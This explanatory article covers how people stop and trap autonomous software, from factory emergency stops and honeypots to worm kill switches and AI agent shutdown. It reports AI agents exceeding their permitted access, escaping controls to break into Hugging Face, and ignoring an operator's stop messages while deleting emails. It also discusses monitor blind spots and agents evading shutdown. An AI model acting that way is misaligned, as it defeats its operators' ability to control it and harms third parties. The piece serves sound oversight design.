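# Kill switches and decoys: how people stop and trap autonomous software

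## What are kill switches and decoys?

A kill switch is a control that stops a system quickly in an emergency, bypassing its normal shutdown process. A decoy is a fake system, file or credential with no legitimate use that defenders set up to detect, delay or study whoever touches it. Kill switches come from machinery, such as the red button on a factory saw or the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. Digital decoys date back at least to the 1980s, when the astronomer Clifford Stoll planted fake files to track a hacker in his laboratory's computers. Today people use both to keep control of programs that act without prior approval.

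### Software that acts on its own

Autonomous software is any program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. An example is a program that buys and sells shares by its own rules. Such a program isn't malicious, and its operator (the person or organisation that runs a system and is entitled to stop it) wants it to keep running unless something goes wrong.

NIST, the US standards agency, defines malicious software as software intended to perform an unauthorized process that harms a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A program that copies a user's passwords and sends them to a thief fits the definition. Much malicious software is also autonomous, because a thief cannot operate every infected computer by hand.

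A worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine. A worm called ChainDrop appeared in August 2026 and infected more than 430 packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that programmers download and build on. Muncaster (2026) reported in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* that it steals programmers' login credentials and uses them to infect more packages.

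A botnet is a set of infected machines that take orders from one controller, usually without their owners' knowledge. The controller often sends these orders through a command-and-control server, a machine or channel they run. Some botnets have no such server. In Sality, a botnet active since at least 2003, the infected computers communicated directly with each other, according to Martin (2026), in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*.

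An AI agent is autonomous software in which a language model decides the next action and uses tools, such as a web browser or a payment account, to carry it out. An agent asked to find a supplier, for example, would visit websites, compare prices and fill in the order form. Ted Lieu, a California congressman, described the change as a move "from AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions" in a statement that CFO Dive reported in July 2026. For anyone who may have to stop an agent, the important difference from a worm is that nobody wrote down the agent's next step in advance.

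### Preventive and reactive control

Preventive control limits in advance what a program can do. IEEE's *Computer worms* explains that patching is the main preventive measure against worms, because they consistently exploit flaws that already have fixes. Dividing a network into sections also helps, because an infected machine then cannot reach all the others. Similarly, people can limit an AI agent by not giving it, for example, a payment account or an internet connection.

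Kill switches and decoys are forms of reactive control, which means acting once a system misbehaves. People install them in advance, but a switch does nothing until someone or something triggers it, and a decoy yields nothing until an intruder touches it. Because an emergency stop helps only if somebody sees the danger and presses it, safety engineers treat it as a supplement to automatic protections such as the guard over a saw blade.

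The case for having reactive controls anyway is that prevention fails. In *Honeypots*, an early and influential account of decoys, Spitzner (2003) says the whole purpose of detection is to identify a breakdown in prevention, which will happen sooner or later if only because humans are involved. But a reactive control can't prevent what the program does before someone stops it. That may be tolerable for a leaked password or a bad trade, but when harm happens in seconds and nobody can undo it, a kill switch is a poor substitute for never having given the program the means to cause it.

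Reactive and preventive controls overlap somewhat, because a reactive control can prevent an attack without being triggered. Spitzner points out that an attacker who knows a network contains decoys, but not which machines they are, may leave the network alone.

### What counts as a kill switch

Researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describe kill switches as means to rapidly shut down processes that people believe are contributing to an ongoing harmful event (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026, *AI Kill Switches*). The word "believe" matters because whoever uses the switch will often do so before they are sure what is happening.

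In an ordinary shutdown, the program finishes or saves its work and nothing breaks. Designers of kill switches give up this orderly process for speed and accept damage to the equipment if necessary. A pause suspends the work so that it can resume later, while a throttle lets it continue more slowly or with fewer resources. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, separately lists throttling an AI system, disabling one of its capabilities, suspending it, shutting it down, and moving the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The last measure matters because a hospital or a bank may be using the system that has to be stopped.

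Companies use the term "kill switch" more loosely, sometimes for a pause. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* lists, among "common types of kill switches", a hard stop, which cuts an agent's network connections and revokes its access keys, and a "session quarantine", which pauses one troublesome task without crashing the agent. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from the Salesforce-owned software company MuleSoft that can halt anything from a single request to a whole company account.

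A kill switch's breadth is separate from its speed. It can cut the power to one chip or to an entire data centre, and Feldgoise and colleagues warn that broader actions may do more collateral damage.

A kill switch's location also matters. Lee, Kim and Park (2025) observe in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* that in industry, the means of halting a running process lies outside the process. A circuit breaker works whatever the program does, but a stop button that sends the program a request works only if the program complies. The paper distinguishes an internal AI kill switch, which changes the agent itself and so needs privileged access to it, from an external one, which acts only through what the agent reads, such as a line of text on a web page. The external switch meets the paper's own standard of being outside the agent, but it still works only if the agent comes across the text and obeys it.

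All these switches were built in on purpose. Defenders facing an attacker's program have no built-in switch to use, but they sometimes find one by accident or through analysis. In 2017, the WannaCry worm stopped spreading after a researcher registered a web address it was checking. Unlike a built-in switch, which an operator can test in advance and maintain, a discovered switch is an accident of the attacker's code, and the attacker can remove it from the next version. Finding one can also be hard work. To cut more than 15,000 computers off from Sality's controllers, the security company CrowdStrike had to take the malware apart and use its own communication system against it. A CrowdStrike researcher called this the most complex botnet takeover the company had ever conducted.

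### What counts as a decoy

Spitzner defined a honeypot as a resource whose "value lies in unauthorized or illicit use". A bank's real server receives thousands of legitimate visits, which make the bad ones hard to pick out. A server that no customer or employee has any reason to visit should receive none, so almost any contact with it is suspect. Spitzner gives the example of a system that raises 10 alerts a day instead of 10,000. However, a decoy cannot detect attacks that do not touch it.

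Decoys come in several forms:

- A honeypot is a decoy computer or service that defenders build for others to probe and attack. In its glossary, under *honeypot*, NIST includes single files too, and explains that the thing should attract intruders "like honey is attractive to bears".
- A honeytoken is a decoy piece of data, such as a false password, whose use raises an alarm. The security specialist Augusto Paes de Barros coined the word in 2003.
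- A tarpit is a decoy that holds an automated visitor in slow or endless exchanges.
- A sinkhole is a server that defenders run to receive the traffic meant for a command-and-control server.

The classic honeytoken, described in a 2003 Symantec article, is a fake patient record under the name John F. Kennedy in a hospital database. Hundreds of employees may have good reason to open thousands of records, and it is difficult to keep track of who may see what. Nobody has a reason to open the fake record, so opening it raises an alarm. The same article notes that a honeytoken may reveal only unauthorized behaviour, and that the culprit could be a confused employee who means no harm.

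The best-known tarpit is LaBrea, which Tom Liston wrote in response to Code Red, a worm that spread in 2001 by scanning the internet for vulnerable machines. LaBrea answers for unused network addresses, accepts the worm's connection and then ignores it, which keeps the worm waiting. In *Tom Liston talks about LaBrea*, Liston doubted that he could stop the infected machines from scanning but thought he could slow them down. A correspondent who tried the technique reported that about six infected machines hit his network each minute and together lost some 15 minutes of attack time, or about two and a half minutes per connection.

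Sinkholes are the hardest to classify because they act as both decoys and kill switches. Defenders usually make one by taking over the domain name that infected machines contact for instructions and pointing it at a harmless server (Shadowserver, *Sinkhole Events & Sinkhole HTTP Reports*, 2022). Shadowserver, a non-profit security organisation, has done this to nearly three million devices (NCSC Ireland, *Sinkhole HTTP Events Report*) in BADBOX 2.0, a botnet made up mostly of Android devices, many of them infected before anyone bought them. A sinkhole is a decoy, like a honeypot, because infected machines connect to it as if it were their controller, which reveals their addresses. It is also a partial kill switch because it cuts them off from the real controller's orders, though the malicious software stays on each device until somebody cleans it.

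### Notice, decide, act, check

Stopping a program takes four steps. Somebody has to notice that something is wrong, decide what to do, act, and check that the action worked. A worker at a saw does all of this alone in a second or two. With software, different people usually handle the different steps, and they often work for different organisations.

OpenAI's current procedure divides the work between an AI monitor and human staff. The company adopted it after its agents escaped their controls and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. The monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. Staff then have 30 minutes to identify a false alarm, and if they do not, Axios reports, they must pause the activity. This makes pausing the default, so the agent doesn't keep running just because staff are hesitant or confused.

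Feldgoise and colleagues list what the person ordering a shutdown needs to know, including where the incident comes from, which is the least disruptive measure that would halt it, and who controls that measure and how to reach them. Whoever controls it may well be a cloud provider or a network company with no other connection to the AI system. They also ask how anyone will verify the result. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a company that received a shutdown order would have to confirm that it had complied, and the Department of Homeland Security would then verify this by audit, inspection or other forensic review. Verification matters because a program that has stopped on one machine may still have a copy running elsewhere.

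A decoy mainly helps with the first step, noticing, and a kill switch with the third, acting, but their roles overlap somewhat. A tarpit allows more time for the decision, and a sinkhole helps with the checking, because a machine that still contacts it is still infected.

Each step depends on the one before it, so a better switch cannot make up for poor detection. In a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, its AI model from early 2026, Anthropic described ten trials of its automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in every trial and caught only 8 every time. If it caught each of the other 12 in some trials but not all, its average catch rate was between 23% and 47%. Even a flawless kill switch that relied on this monitoring would then have had no signal to act on for more than half of the attacks, on average.

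### Four grades of adversary

How useful a control is also depends on the adversary. When a control gets in the way, sometimes a person adjusts the software, and sometimes the software adjusts itself.

A fixed program does not adjust. Code Red kept connecting to addresses that LaBrea had made up because its author had not programmed it to recognise a tarpit. Fixed programs are dangerous because they are fast and numerous, but a control that works on one copy generally works on all of them.

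When a person steers a program, the software may be just as rigid, but its controllers learn. Emotet was a criminal network that spread malicious software by email. Police forces crippled it in early 2021 and sent its victims' traffic to a sinkhole, but Shadowserver notes that it was back by the last quarter of the year. Defenders facing this kind of adversary have to plan for a second attempt, though they can expect some time before it comes.

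An adaptive program makes its own adjustments while it runs. If an AI agent's password stops working, the agent may look for another way into the same system because its task is unfinished. It can do this without recognizing that a person is trying to stop it, since a revoked password and a broken one look the same to it. Defenders therefore lose the time that human controllers would need to regroup.

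Finally, a program may take the monitor, the decoy or the switch into account when it plans. It could behave well whenever it identifies a possible trap, or disable the switch before doing anything that would make someone use it. The House bill's list of incidents includes such conduct, covering interference with a lawful instruction to shut down and the concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.

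The shutdown problem, as philosophers and computer scientists call it, is the task of designing agents that respond properly to being switched off. People disagree about how worrying it is. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that existing presentations of the problem, both informal and formal, need substantial further assumptions and evidence before they can support fears of an existential catastrophe.

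An "adaptive adversary" is any attacker, human or program, that changes its behaviour in response to the defence, so the term covers every grade above the fixed program. The grades describe behaviour in a particular encounter, and the same product can fall into different grades at different times. An AI agent might unwittingly trigger a honeytoken, later find its way around a blocked account, and eventually work out that someone is watching.

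## What makes a shutdown control dependable and fast enough?

A kill switch may fail when somebody presses it, or it may work too late. Factory engineers have long experience of building reliable stops, and most of it carries over to software. Speed is a bigger problem in software than in factories, because a program can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anybody notices.

### Emergency stops on machines

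IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the power. According to Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?*, a category 0 stop cuts the power to the motors immediately, and the machine comes to rest without control. A category 1 stop uses the power to bring the machine to rest under control and then cuts it. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to rest under control but leaves the power on.

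Cutting the power immediately is not always the safest way to stop a machine. Computer-controlled milling machines, for example, slow down before the power goes off to avoid damaging the workpiece or the cutting tool, according to the trade magazine Control Design. The risk is greater with a crane, because its load hangs in the air. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to ensure that a load cannot fall freely, even if the power fails completely or the operator stops operating the machine.

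On the industrial robot described in ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*, an emergency stop is always category 0 or 1. A category 2 stop leaves the machine powered, so a later fault could set it moving again. After a category 2 stop, robots made by Universal Robots therefore keep checking that the arm has not moved.

A stop button also has to work when its own wiring fails. Engineers therefore run a current through the button all the time, which holds the motor's power switch closed. Pressing the button breaks the circuit and stops the motor, and so does a cut wire or a loose terminal. If the button instead had to send a current to stop the motor, a broken wire would disable it, and nobody would find out until they needed it. The constant-current design is called fail-safe, although it means that some faults stop a machine that is working properly. The contacts inside the power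 switch can also weld together, and then the motor keeps running even when someone presses the button.

The dead man's switch applies the same idea to the person in charge. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, describes the version that workers carry when they must stand next to a live robot. The robot moves only while the worker holds the three-position switch in its middle position. Letting go or squeezing hard stops the robot, which matters because a frightened person may do either. The robot's speed is also limited to 250 millimetres per second in this mode, to give the worker time to get out of the way.

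A watchdog timer works like a dead man's switch, but it monitors the machine's software instead of the worker. The timer counts down, and the software has to keep resetting it, perhaps ten times a second. If the software freezes, the timer runs out, and a separate circuit restarts the computer or cuts the power. However, a watchdog detects only missed resets, so it won't catch a program that does the wrong thing while still resetting the timer.

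All these devices sit outside the thing they stop, and nothing in normal operation can overrule them. Under the EU regulation, for example, the controls inside a platform that lifts people must override any other control of the same movement, except the emergency stop. The Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* adds that emergency stops must be available everywhere somebody might need one, a requirement that is easy to forget in software.

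### How often a stop fails when someone needs it

Engineers measure dependability by the average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a stop doesn't work when somebody needs it. Only dangerous faults count towards it. People notice and repair a fault that stops the machine, but a dangerous fault disables the stop button while the machine keeps running, so it stays hidden until somebody tests the button or needs it.

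Let λ be the rate of dangerous faults per hour and T the number of hours between tests. Just after a test, the chance that a hidden fault is present is zero. It then rises steadily and reaches about λT just before the next test. Its average over the interval is therefore

**λT / 2**

The formula is an approximation that works when λT is small. For a stop that develops 2 dangerous faults per million hours and is tested once a year, it gives 0.000002 × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.0088, which means roughly one press in 114 would do nothing. Monthly tests lower the figure to 0.00073, the same improvement as cutting the fault rate to a twelfth. This assumes that the test exercises everything from the button to the motor and doesn't wear any of it out.

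The other way to improve the figure is to add a second channel, a separate circuit that can stop the machine by itself. The stop then fails only if both channels fail. At a time t after the last test, the chance that both have hidden faults is about (λt)². Over the test interval this averages (λT)²/3, or about 0.0001, so the second channel cuts the average chance of failure by a factor of 86.

That holds only if the two channels fail for unrelated reasons, but their failures often share a cause. The parts may come from the same bad batch, or the same technician may have wired both wrongly. If a tenth of dangerous faults affect both channels at once, those shared faults contribute 0.1 × λT/2, or 0.00088. The unrelated faults add only 0.00008, for a total of 0.00096.

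| Arrangement | Average probability of failure on demand | Roughly one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| One channel, yearly test | 0.0088 | 114 demands |
| One channel, monthly test | 0.00073 | 1,370 demands |
| Two channels, yearly test, no shared faults | 0.0001 | 9,800 demands |
| Two channels, yearly test, one fault in ten shared | 0.00096 | 1,040 demands |

So the second channel now reduces the risk of a failed stop only ninefold, and more than 90% of the remaining risk comes from the shared faults. A third channel of the same kind would hardly help. For the same reason, the EU regulation generally requires a platform that lifts people on ropes to have at least two independent ropes, each with its own anchorage, so that one failed anchorage does not release both.

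Formal safety ratings depend on much the same factors. *Robot Safety Standards & Functional Safety* lists the rate of dangerous failures, the share of dangerous faults that the equipment's own diagnostics detect, the interval between tests, and the amount of redundancy.

### Why an adversary breaks the arithmetic

These calculations cover accidental failures. A power switch may weld shut by accident, but not because someone is about to press the button, and when one channel fails, nothing deliberately disables the other. An adversary can choose when to attack and can target both channels.

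Suppose an intruder has a 1% chance of disabling each of two channels. If the two attempts were unrelated, the chance of disabling both would be 1 in 10,000. But if both channels are controlled from the same administrator account, an intruder who gets into that account can disable both, and the chance is back to 1%. The share of common faults has risen from the tenth used above to 100%. The intruder can also try repeatedly. At 1% per attempt, 300 unrelated attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success.

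Many workloads in OpenAI's research systems shared one credential for an internal server that supplied software packages, according to the company's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. In June, agents found a previously unknown flaw that let them turn this ordinary credential into administrator access. The report concludes that companies need several overlapping and independent controls, so that a group of agents has to defeat all of them at once, and that they should expect models to attack the controls themselves.

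Kill switches should be independent of each other, but two from different suppliers are not independent if staff log in to both through the same identity system. They need to be separate in whatever an intruder would exploit, which usually means accounts, networks and software.

Even then, nobody can calculate a reliable figure to replace 0.0001. A rate of faults per million hours comes from watching many similar parts wear out. An adversary has no such rate, because its chance of success depends on what it knows and how long it keeps trying. Testing still helps, but the tester has to try to defeat the control as well as press the button. OpenAI says it is developing tools that use its own models to run such tests regularly.

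### Stopping a program

On Linux and macOS, the usual way to stop a program is to send it a termination signal, which requests that it exit. A well-behaved program saves its work and exits, but its author can write it to ignore the signal, and a program that is stuck may never respond. A forced kill uses a different signal that cannot be intercepted, and the operating system stops running the program.

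Many tools combine a request to stop with a forced kill. By default, Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, sends the request, waits ten seconds and then forces the kill. This is the software counterpart of a category 1 stop, and it's a sensible default because killing a program while it's writing a file can damage the file.

People can also control AI agents with typed messages, a weaker kind of request. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who worked on AI safety as director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was running the open-source agent OpenClaw on a Mac mini at home and giving it instructions from her phone. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that she asked it to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to, but it started deleting emails anyway.

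Screenshots she published, partly reproduced in Landymore's *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, show her typing "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent carried on. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in a post quoted in Ahmed's *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (2026). She had to run to the Mac mini and kill the processes there, which worked. By the agent's own account afterwards, it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails.

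The agent had probably lost the instruction to wait. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so when an agent's session outgrows the limit, the software compresses the older part into a summary. Yue had tried the agent for weeks on a small test inbox without trouble, but her real inbox was much bigger. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records her explanation that the instruction disappeared when the session was compressed.

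That doesn't explain why the later messages failed, since they were new. Tom's Hardware mentions readers who told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in command, a plain "stop". If they were right, the agent did have a kind of stop button, but it worked only for somebody who typed the right word and nothing else. Her actual messages were ordinary text for the model to weigh against the job it was already doing. Krebs on Security (2026) describes her as frantically pleading with a preoccupied bot, and pleading is about right for a control that depends on the program's cooperation. (Whether models want to comply is a separate question. A stop that bypasses the model works either way.)

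Yue noticed the problem quickly and knew what to do, but she didn't have a forced kill within reach, which The Motor Control Warehouse says factories need. An operator who gives orders from a phone needs a stop control on the phone that sends the command directly to the operating system instead of through the conversation.

A forced kill is also limited because it only ends a process on one machine. It doesn't restore deleted emails, and any other programs the process started may keep running. On many servers, a supervising program restarts whatever stops, which is useful after a crash but interferes with an emergency shutdown. Work that the agent has already handed to another company's computers will also continue.

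Operators can get around some of this by revoking the agent's credentials, the passwords and keys it uses to reach other services. The agent may keep running, but it can no longer open the mailbox or spend the money. This works wherever the agent's copies are running, as long as each service checks the credential every time it is used. Some services instead accept a token, or temporary pass, until it expires. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents obtained access tokens from the package server that were valid for a year. They also found 14 other people's Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, and OpenAI could not revoke those itself.

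It is safer to issue permissions that expire unless somebody renews them. If a permission lasts five minutes, the agent loses access within five minutes of the last renewal, even if the operator's systems have crashed and nobody can send a command. This works like a dead man's switch and has the same drawback, since healthy agents also stop if the renewal service fails. Shorter permissions stop a bad agent sooner but make it more likely that healthy agents will be interrupted. Renewal must also depend on some evidence that the agent is working as intended, because expiry offers no protection if the agent can renew its own permission or a script renews it regardless.

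### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The best-documented case of a stop that came too late is from the stock market. For about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital, a large American broker, made stock trades that nobody wanted. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) puts the loss at more than $460 million, which works out to about $10 million a minute.

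The program, called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones to send to the exchanges. Knight was installing a new version on eight servers, and a technician missed one. That server still held old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new version reused a setting that had once switched the old code on, so when orders with that setting arrived, the missed server ran the old code.

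The old code originally had its own stop, which counted the shares already bought or sold and ended trading when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function elsewhere in the program, which disabled the stop, and didn't retest the old code. When the old code ran again seven years later, the stop failed immediately, and SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. A yearly hardware test would not have found the fault, because it came from a change to the program rather than from wear. Knight needed to test the stop after making that change.

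Before the market opened that morning, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and an error in the old code. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts. But the monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit, raised no automatic alarm, and lagged on a busy morning.

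The account did have a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could block orders. By the end, the firm held about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. At the average rate those positions grew, a working limit would have tripped in less than a second.

Staff tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which set off the old code on those servers too and made the problem worse. Knight had no written procedure for such incidents, and the SEC found that its technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. This seems to me the most useful finding in the order, because staff can look for the fault after they disconnect the system.

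### What the trading rules require

Knight was already breaking the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which was adopted in November 2010 and which brokers had to follow from July 2011. Under the rule, any broker with direct access to an exchange must have controls that block orders exceeding preset credit or capital limits for a customer or the firm. The controls must also block orders with clearly wrong prices or sizes and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

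Knight Capital's staff had reviewed its controls by listing them and confirming that they worked as intended, but didn't ask what would happen if SMARS itself went wrong. The firm paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under Rule 15c3-5. In *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the law firm WilmerHale advises other brokers to have, among other measures, controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

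In the European Union, Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality" since January 2018. A firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. Its monitoring must also produce alerts within five seconds of the event, in which time a firm losing money at Knight's rate would lose about $850,000. A companion regulation, 2017/584, requires exchanges to have their own kill functionality, so that an exchange can cancel a member's orders from its own computers when the member is technically unable to do so.

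Cancelling unexecuted orders would not have been enough at Knight, however, because its orders became completed trades almost as fast as SMARS sent them, and a kill switch cannot cancel a completed trade. The American approach of blocking orders before they leave the firm suits that kind of failure better. A firm needs both controls, because a block that depends on preset limits will miss a problem that stays within them.

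### When to stop

Knight's staff could see that something was wrong but not what it was. People deciding whether to shut a system down are usually in that position, and they have a simple way to work out how sure they need to be.

Let p be the probability that the failure is real. Let C be the cost of stopping a system that was in fact healthy, and L the loss from failing to stop one that wasn't. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and carrying on has an expected cost of p × L. Stopping is the cheaper choice when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to

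**p > C / (C + L)**

If a false stop costs a shop $5,000 in lost sales and a missed failure costs $95,000, the shop should stop its agent once the probability of a real failure passes 5%. If it often stops the agent near that threshold, it should expect most stops to be false alarms. This is consistent with a good rule, even though the staff will feel that the rule is wrong.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule fits this pattern, because staff should pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" that a severe alert is false. OpenAI doesn't give a probability, but if "conclusively" means 99% sure, staff should pause whenever the chance of a real failure is above 1%. That makes sense if a missed failure does at least 99 times as much harm as a needless pause. This is easy to believe for an internal test, because a pause wastes some computing time and annoys some researchers, while a missed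 failure could mean another break-in at another company.

The default also corrects for staff's tendency to set the threshold for stopping too high. They are blamed for stopping a healthy system, whereas the loss from a missed failure may fall on strangers, as it did on Hugging Face. On 27 June, more than a week before the break-in began, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research network. Staff traced it to agents that were using the package server to exchange messages and get into other machines. The on-call responders advised that the test did not need to stop. The alert was accurate, so under this rule they should have paused the test.

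What the threshold leaves out is the harm that happens while people are making up their minds. Suppose that a check takes w minutes and settles the question, and that a real failure does r dollars of damage a minute. Checking before acting avoids a needless stop if the alarm is false, but costs r × w if it is real. It is therefore better to stop first and check afterwards when

**p > C / (C + r × w)**

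This is the same formula, with the damage done during the check in place of the whole loss. Knight was losing $10 million a minute. If a needless halt would have cost $1 million, even a one-minute check was worth making only if the probability of a real failure was below 9%. For an agent that wastes $1,000 a minute, where a needless stop costs $100,000, a half-hour check is worth making if that probability is below 77%.

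Thirty minutes is therefore a reasonable allowance for slow failures but far too long for fast ones. In one fast failure on OpenAI's own timeline, an agent uploaded a booby-trapped dataset to Hugging Face at 4:35 a.m. on 11 July, and by 5:04 agents had posted Hugging Face's live credentials on their shared message board. A 30-minute check that began with the upload would have ended a minute too late. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may well be true, but it is an estimate made in hindsight about a failure the company has since studied closely, and the next failure may give less warning.

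### Automatic and human triggers

An automatic trigger removes the delay of waiting for a person to act, and there is no real alternative when losses mount as fast as Knight's did. According to a footnote in the SEC order, one trading group elsewhere in the firm had some strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit and loss limits.

The difficulty is false alarms. Suppose a monitor watches 10,000 agent runs a day, one of which is dangerous. It catches 90% of dangerous runs and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. On an average day it raises 0.9 correct alerts and 10 false ones, so about 8% of alerts are correct. By the threshold above, stopping automatically on every alert is worthwhile only if a missed failure does at least 11 times as much harm as a needless stop. If there is time for a person to check each alert before stopping a run, a considerably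 larger share of stops can be correct.

Human operators sleep, ignore alerts when they get too many, and may talk themselves out of acting. An automatic trigger is more consistent, but an adversary who learns what sets it off can use it to shut down a healthy system. If that system runs a hospital or a payment network, the shutdown may be the harm the adversary wants.

Because the threshold depends on how much disruption a false stop causes, one option is to automate only a minor stop and leave the more disruptive one to people. Stock exchanges do this. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, an automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the main stock-index future for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. A five-second pause causes so little disruption that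 the exchange can trigger it on weak evidence. An AI developer could similarly freeze a suspicious agent and keep its memory intact, so that staff can either let the agent resume or shut it down.

At OpenAI, people still decide whether to stop a test, but the company is working on a dead man's switch that would end the test if the staff it pages don't respond within a short period. This wouldn't help when somebody responds promptly but makes the wrong decision, as happened on 27 June. OpenAI is also building tools to halt tests across the whole company by type of agent or task, so that responders don't have to find each one.

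In September 2026, OpenAI told two members of Congress that it was building automated shutdown capabilities. The end goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). Autonomous shutdown is the right direction for failures that unfold in seconds, provided that the agents cannot reach the trigger, the credentials it uses or the machines it runs on.

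## How have worms and botnets been shut down?

Defenders can occasionally stop a worm or botnet by using a check that its author left in the program. More often, they find something every copy needs, such as a server or a web address, and take control of it.

### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a worm written by Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, began to spread across the internet, which then connected mostly universities and research centres. It broke into thousands of machines and infected the same ones repeatedly, and many slowed down or failed under the load. It didn't destroy files.

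Morris had tried to prevent this. A new copy looked for other copies on the same machine by connecting to a particular port, a numbered channel for network traffic. If another copy answered correctly, the two exchanged random numbers to decide which would quit.

An administrator could have turned this check into a kill switch by running a fake worm on that port to make real copies quit. According to court documents described in eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*, Morris feared that administrators would program their computers to answer falsely that they already had a copy, so he made the worm copy itself anyway on every seventh "yes". *The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988), based on versions of the worm decompiled within weeks of the outbreak, gives the same ratio but a slightly different rule. A new copy had a 1 in 7 chance of skipping the check and all later ones. Spafford's account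 of what the worm did is more reliable because it comes from the code.

One in seven copies of the worm skipped the check, and the worm kept reinfecting machines. The chance that *n* copies in a row all made the check is (6/7)ⁿ, which is 21% for ten copies and under 5% for twenty. A fake worm would therefore have reduced the number of copies without keeping the machine clean. Even a copy that was set to quit kept guessing passwords for a while first.

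The rule also defeated Morris's attempt to limit the load. Seventy infections of one machine would leave about ten copies that never quit, and Spafford found that any error during the exchange also left a copy that never quit.

People stopped the worm one machine at a time. Within 12 hours, a group at Berkeley had published interim measures. One was a patch for the mail program that the worm exploited, and another was to rename the compiler, which the worm needed to build part of itself on each new machine. The advice spread slowly because many sites had disconnected from the network to protect themselves. Even so, the worm was gone from most computers within 48 to 72 hours, according to a history published by the IETF, the internet's main standards body.

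That was quick, but the internet of 1988 was small and skilled staff ran many of its machines. The measures worked only on machines where somebody applied them. A check inside a worm can replace that work only if every copy acts on it.

### WannaCry

Each copy of the WannaCry worm stopped whenever it found its kill switch active. The worm appeared on 12 May 2017 and spread to more than 200,000 computers in 150 countries, including many in Britain's National Health Service. It encrypted their files and demanded $300 in bitcoin. It got in through a flaw in Windows file sharing that Microsoft had patched two months earlier.

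Its check worked as follows:

1. An infected machine found an unpatched one, copied the worm's file onto it and ran the file.
2. The file tried to connect to a long, meaningless web address that nobody had registered.
3. If the connection failed, the worm began looking for more victims and encrypted the machine's files.
4. If the connection succeeded, the worm exited without doing either.

In *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), Marcus Hutchins, a British botnet researcher writing as MalwareTech, describes how the worm's connection came to succeed. He got a sample of the worm from another researcher, saw it try to contact an unregistered address, and registered the address at once. He had registered several thousand such addresses in the previous year, and he expected this one to show him how many machines were infected. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't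 inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) points out that registering such addresses was so common that somebody was bound to register this one.

For several hours Hutchins did not know what he had done. First, a colleague who had read the code told him that registering the address had set off the encryption. Then another researcher posted that it had prevented the encryption. Hutchins ran the sample again, and nothing happened. When he blocked the address on his test machine, the worm encrypted the machine, which confirmed that the registration had stopped it.

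He had triggered the kill switch without knowing what it would do. This turned out well, but the malware's author could just as easily have reversed the check.

The check may have been a deliberate stop in case the attack got out of hand. Hutchins came to think it was a clumsy defence against analysis. Researchers run suspicious programs in a sandbox, an isolated test system, and some sandboxes answer every web request so that the program behaves as if it were online. An answer from an unregistered address is therefore a sign of a sandbox. Another malicious program, Necurs, tries five random addresses and exits if they all lead to the same place. WannaCry used one fixed address, so a single registration made every online computer look like a sandbox. In *WannaCry Aftershock*, a study for the security company Sophos, Mackenzie also considers this explanation more likely. It fits the facts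 better, because an author who wanted a private stop had little reason to use an address that any stranger could buy.

### What registering the address did not fix

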